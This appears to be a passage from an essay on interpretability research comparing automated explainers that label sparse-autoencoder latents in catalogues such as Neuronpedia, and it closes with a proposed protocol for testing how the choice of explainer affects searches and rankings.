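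In a small test, three people each saw labels for 50 latents and chose which of two similar texts would activate each latent. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers. The participants averaged 31.0 with the default labels, 37.3 with GPT-5's, 40.7 with Claude's and 43.7 with SAEExplainer's. With so few latents, the order of GPT-5 and Claude is uncertain, but the default labels clearly helped people much less than the newer ones.

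A new label can outscore the old one without being entirely right. For latent 31936 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5's label on Neuronpedia is "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", while SAEExplainer's describes film titles that include the word "Hates". A text written from GPT-5's label, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, did not activate the latent. One written from SAEExplainer's label, listing three films with "Hates" in their titles, activated it at 12.44, four times the highest level in Neuronpedia's records. He et al. call GPT-5's label a false abstraction. But "hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", so GPT-5's label covers the right word and is far too broad. The second text combines the word with film titles, so it can't show whether the titles matter. Testing a sentence such as "My brother hates mushrooms" would show whether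 they do.

### New methods with the same explainer

A label also depends on more than which model wrote it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 both for the Neuronpedia labels it tested and for its own method, an agent. The agent proposes four explanations of a latent, writes sentences to test each one, measures how active the latent is on them, and then accepts, revises or rejects the explanation. The researchers tested ten latents in each of four layers of three models.

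Averaged over the 12 layers, 30% of the sentences written from Neuronpedia's labels strongly activated the latent, compared with 59% of those written from the agent's labels. This gain is larger than that from replacing the default labels with GPT-5's in the previous comparison, though the latents differ. The results for each layer are noisy because they cover only ten latents, but the agent did better on all 12 layers. The average simulation score improved much less, from 0.64 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.71 with the agent's.

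In one example, Neuronpedia's label for latent 24625 in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B describes English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't". An explainer that only reads activating examples might infer the broader rule from a few instances of "can't", because those examples don't rule it out.

Han and colleagues say that different language models often explain the same latent differently, and they give this as a reason for their method, but they don't report measuring it. In their experiments, a single explainer model wrote different explanations once it could run tests.

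In a similar study, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that using an agent did not help with labelling. They compared three sets of labels for 27 latents of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the first set from activating examples alone, using EleutherAI's Delphi software. It wrote the second as an agent with tools for testing its ideas, and human interpretability researchers wrote the third using Neuronpedia's tools. The Delphi labels were new, so the study did not test the catalogue's labels.

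| Labeller | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

In EleutherAI's comparisons, people had scored about as well as models on detection and fuzzing. Here they did far worse, even though they could experiment. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human labels were better but the scorer couldn't use them. For one latent, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which listed "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and "to" in "to date", scored 59%. The two labels cover nearly the same text, so the human label's extra detail probably did confuse the scorer. For another latent, the human label scored 30.5%, far enough below chance that it must have pointed the scorer towards the wrong passages, although the researchers say it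 held up in manual tests.

The human writers followed the team's own five criteria for a good label, which include covering weak activations and effects on the output, and the same team judged the resulting labels. An independent reader might agree that the human labels were better, but none has checked. The scoring problem is real in at least one respect. The agent made little use of its tools for amplifying a latent because their results didn't raise its score. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the latents they looked at are mainly about the next word, and say that all the automatic methods got these wrong.

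Together, the two agent studies show that which method looks better depends on the test. A narrow label like "can't" makes it much easier to write a sentence that activates the latent but adds little to a detection score, so choosing between labels by detection score could leave the less informative one in a catalogue.

### Catalogue labels as training data

*SAEVerbalizer* trains a model to produce the label that a latent has in Neuronpedia's catalogue. The researchers insert the latent's direction into the model's activations instead of giving it passages to read. They used Gemma Scope 2, the dictionaries that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 3 models, and first checked by hand whether the labels were good enough.

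One study sampled 200 random latents from a dictionary of 262,000 in layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the strongest activating examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22, which gives a 95% interval of about 37% to 65% for the share of accurate labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne found only two factually wrong labels among their first 50 latents, but they counted labels that were too broad or too narrow separately, and used a different explainer and a much smaller dictionary.

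To remove bad labels, *SAEVerbalizer* used a language model to check how consistent each latent's activating examples were and how well the label fitted them. The study trained on labels that passed and held back others for testing. A judge model then compared each new label with Neuronpedia's. The judge was told to accept synonyms, strong overlap, and cases where one label is a narrower version of the other, so it would match "names of months" with "names of months in court judgments".

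| Test latents | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| labels that passed the ordinary filter | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| labels that passed a stricter filter | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| strict filter, lowest-numbered latents | 2.5% | 80.5% |

These figures measure agreement in meaning more directly than the embedding similarities in earlier comparisons. The untrained model's labels match 1 to 3% of the time, so the baseline is close to zero, though real but unrelated labels would give a more convincing baseline. The trained model agreed with Neuronpedia on just over half of the latents, even though the judge was lenient and the test labels had passed a quality check. *SAEVerbalizer* cautions that this agreement doesn't make a label correct. When the two differ, Neuronpedia's label could be the wrong one.

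The lowest-numbered latents do better because DeepMind's training method forces them to reconstruct the activations without help from the later ones. Agreement in a catalogue may therefore depend heavily on which part of the dictionary an analyst uses.

It might also matter whether the explainer is the model under study. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe, among other things, what their own latents encode, using existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. They report that a model trained to explain itself generally does better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model is considerably more capable. They attribute part of this advantage to the model's privileged access to its own internals.

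*SAEVerbalizer* reports mixed results from a related test. It used a simple linear map to feed latents from two smaller Gemma models into the trained 27B model, and compared that model with the smaller models trained on their own latents. On the strict test set, the 27B model matched Neuronpedia's labels for 17.4% of the 1B model's latents, compared with 14.7% for the 1B model itself. For the 4B model's latents, the 27B model matched 32.1% and the 4B model 39.4%. The 4B result fits Li and colleagues' claim. In the 1B result, the 27B model's size seems to have outweighed the 1B model's advantage in explaining its own latents. The linear map must lose some information in both cases.

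The explainers behind Neuronpedia's labels are given passages and promoted tokens, whereas these trained models are given the latent's direction, so this doesn't mean that Gemma would write better catalogue labels than GPT-5. A model trained on existing labels can also learn their mistakes.

### What a new explainer could change

The three most common uses of a catalogue depend on its labels to different degrees. The comparison below is an inference from the cases above, because none of these studies ran the same analysis with labels from two explainers.

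Searching for a concept is the use most vulnerable to label errors. Neuronpedia offers a search over more than 50 million latents and other vectors, either by similarity to the text of the labels or by running a passage through the model to see which latents activate. The first kind of search depends entirely on the explainer's labels. With GPT-4o's label, a search for "Italy" would probably miss latent 50817. A new explainer can also remove false hits. Neuronpedia's default label for latent 9706 in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B is "Phrases indicating possession or ownership", so it could turn up in a search for property law, while SAEExplainer labels it as active on the verb "has". The second kind of search needs no labels, so an analyst can use it to check the first, for instance by running 50 sentences about Italy and 50 about other countries through the model.

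Changing the explainer matters less when the labels are used to name the nodes of a circuit. A circuit is a set of latents that together produce some behaviour, and an attribution graph shows how strongly each contributes. These strengths come from the model's own computation, so a new explainer doesn't change the graph unless the analyst merges or drops nodes because of their labels. The analyst's account of the graph could still change. Suppose a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has a node that is active on the names of Texas cities and promotes "Austin". One explainer might label it "cities in Texas" and another "say Austin". With the first label, the model seems to be recalling where Dallas is, and with the second, it seems to be preparing its answer. The explainer's prompt may matter as much as the choice of explainer, since GPT-4o mini's default prompt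 leaves out the promoted tokens. A wrong name is also easier to notice in a graph than in a list, because a node's name should make sense with the neighbouring nodes.

Ranking latents by score depends on which explainer wrote the labels, and a single catalogue can hide this. In the comparison of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the two explainers' top-ten lists usually shared fewer than half of their latents. A catalogue that mixes explainers adds another problem. On layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, 28% of sentences written from a default label activated the latent, compared with 49% of sentences written from a Claude label. If users had requested Claude labels for a few hundred latents, those latents would dominate the top of a ranking by this score even if they were no easier to describe than the rest, and an analyst would mostly find latents that someone had already looked at. She can avoid this by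 ranking only labels from the same explainer and prompt, or by relabelling and rescoring every latent.

### How to test whether an analysis transfers

A direct test of the explainer's effect would run the same analysis on two sets of labels that differ only in the explainer. Existing catalogues can't provide such sets, because the prompt, the passages and the date often change along with the explainer.

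1. Choose a dictionary and fix the activating examples, the prompt and the length of the labels.
2. Have explainer A label every latent twice, in separate runs, and have explainer B do the same.
3. Search each of the four sets of labels for the same concept, with the same embedding model and the same similarity cutoff.
4. Compare the lists of latents that the searches return.

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this takes about 65,500 labels. Paulo and colleagues estimated that an open explainer costs $200 per million labels, so these would cost about $13. A commercial explainer might cost several times as much.

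The second run of each explainer is essential. The results below are invented for an example search for latents about law. The overlap is the Jaccard index, as in the comparison of top-ten lists.

| Lists compared | Latents returned | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first run and second run | 30 and 31 | 24 | 24/37 = 0.65 |
| B, first run and second run | 28 and 27 | 22 | 22/33 = 0.67 |
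| A and B, first runs | 30 and 28 | 18 | 18/40 = 0.45 |

Lists from different explainers overlap by 0.45, compared with about 0.66 for two runs of the same explainer. Changing the explainer therefore lowers overlap by about 0.2 beyond the variation between runs. If repeat runs had overlapped by only 0.47, the explainers would be practically interchangeable for this search, and the analyst's main problem would be that no single run is reliable. Chance contributes little to these overlaps, because two random lists of this size from 16,384 latents would share about 0.05 latents on average.

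The researcher could run legal and non-legal text through the model to check which of the 40 latents respond to law, since the overlap doesn't show which explainer to trust. Suppose that 16 of the 18 shared latents do, along with 7 of the 12 that only A's labels found and 4 of the 10 that only B's labels found. A's list then has 23 legal latents out of 30, and B's has 20 out of 28. Of the 27 legal latents, an analyst who used only A's labels would miss four, and one who used only B's would miss seven.

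Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations from how many animals they catch twice, gives a rough total of 23 × 20 / 16, or about 29 legal latents in the dictionary. About two of these would be missing from both lists. The estimate assumes that the explainers miss latents independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, as with the English-only living-room latent, the real number would be higher.

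A different list may also lead to the same conclusion. If the researcher switches off each list of latents in turn and tests the model on legal questions, accuracy might fall from 80% to 61% with A's list and to 62% with B's, because the 18 shared latents include the most influential ones. The explainers would then be interchangeable for this purpose, despite an overlap of 0.45. One concept is too few to generalise from, so the test would need perhaps 50, some broad, like law, and some narrow, like the Dart programming language. I expect the explainers to disagree most on the narrow ones.
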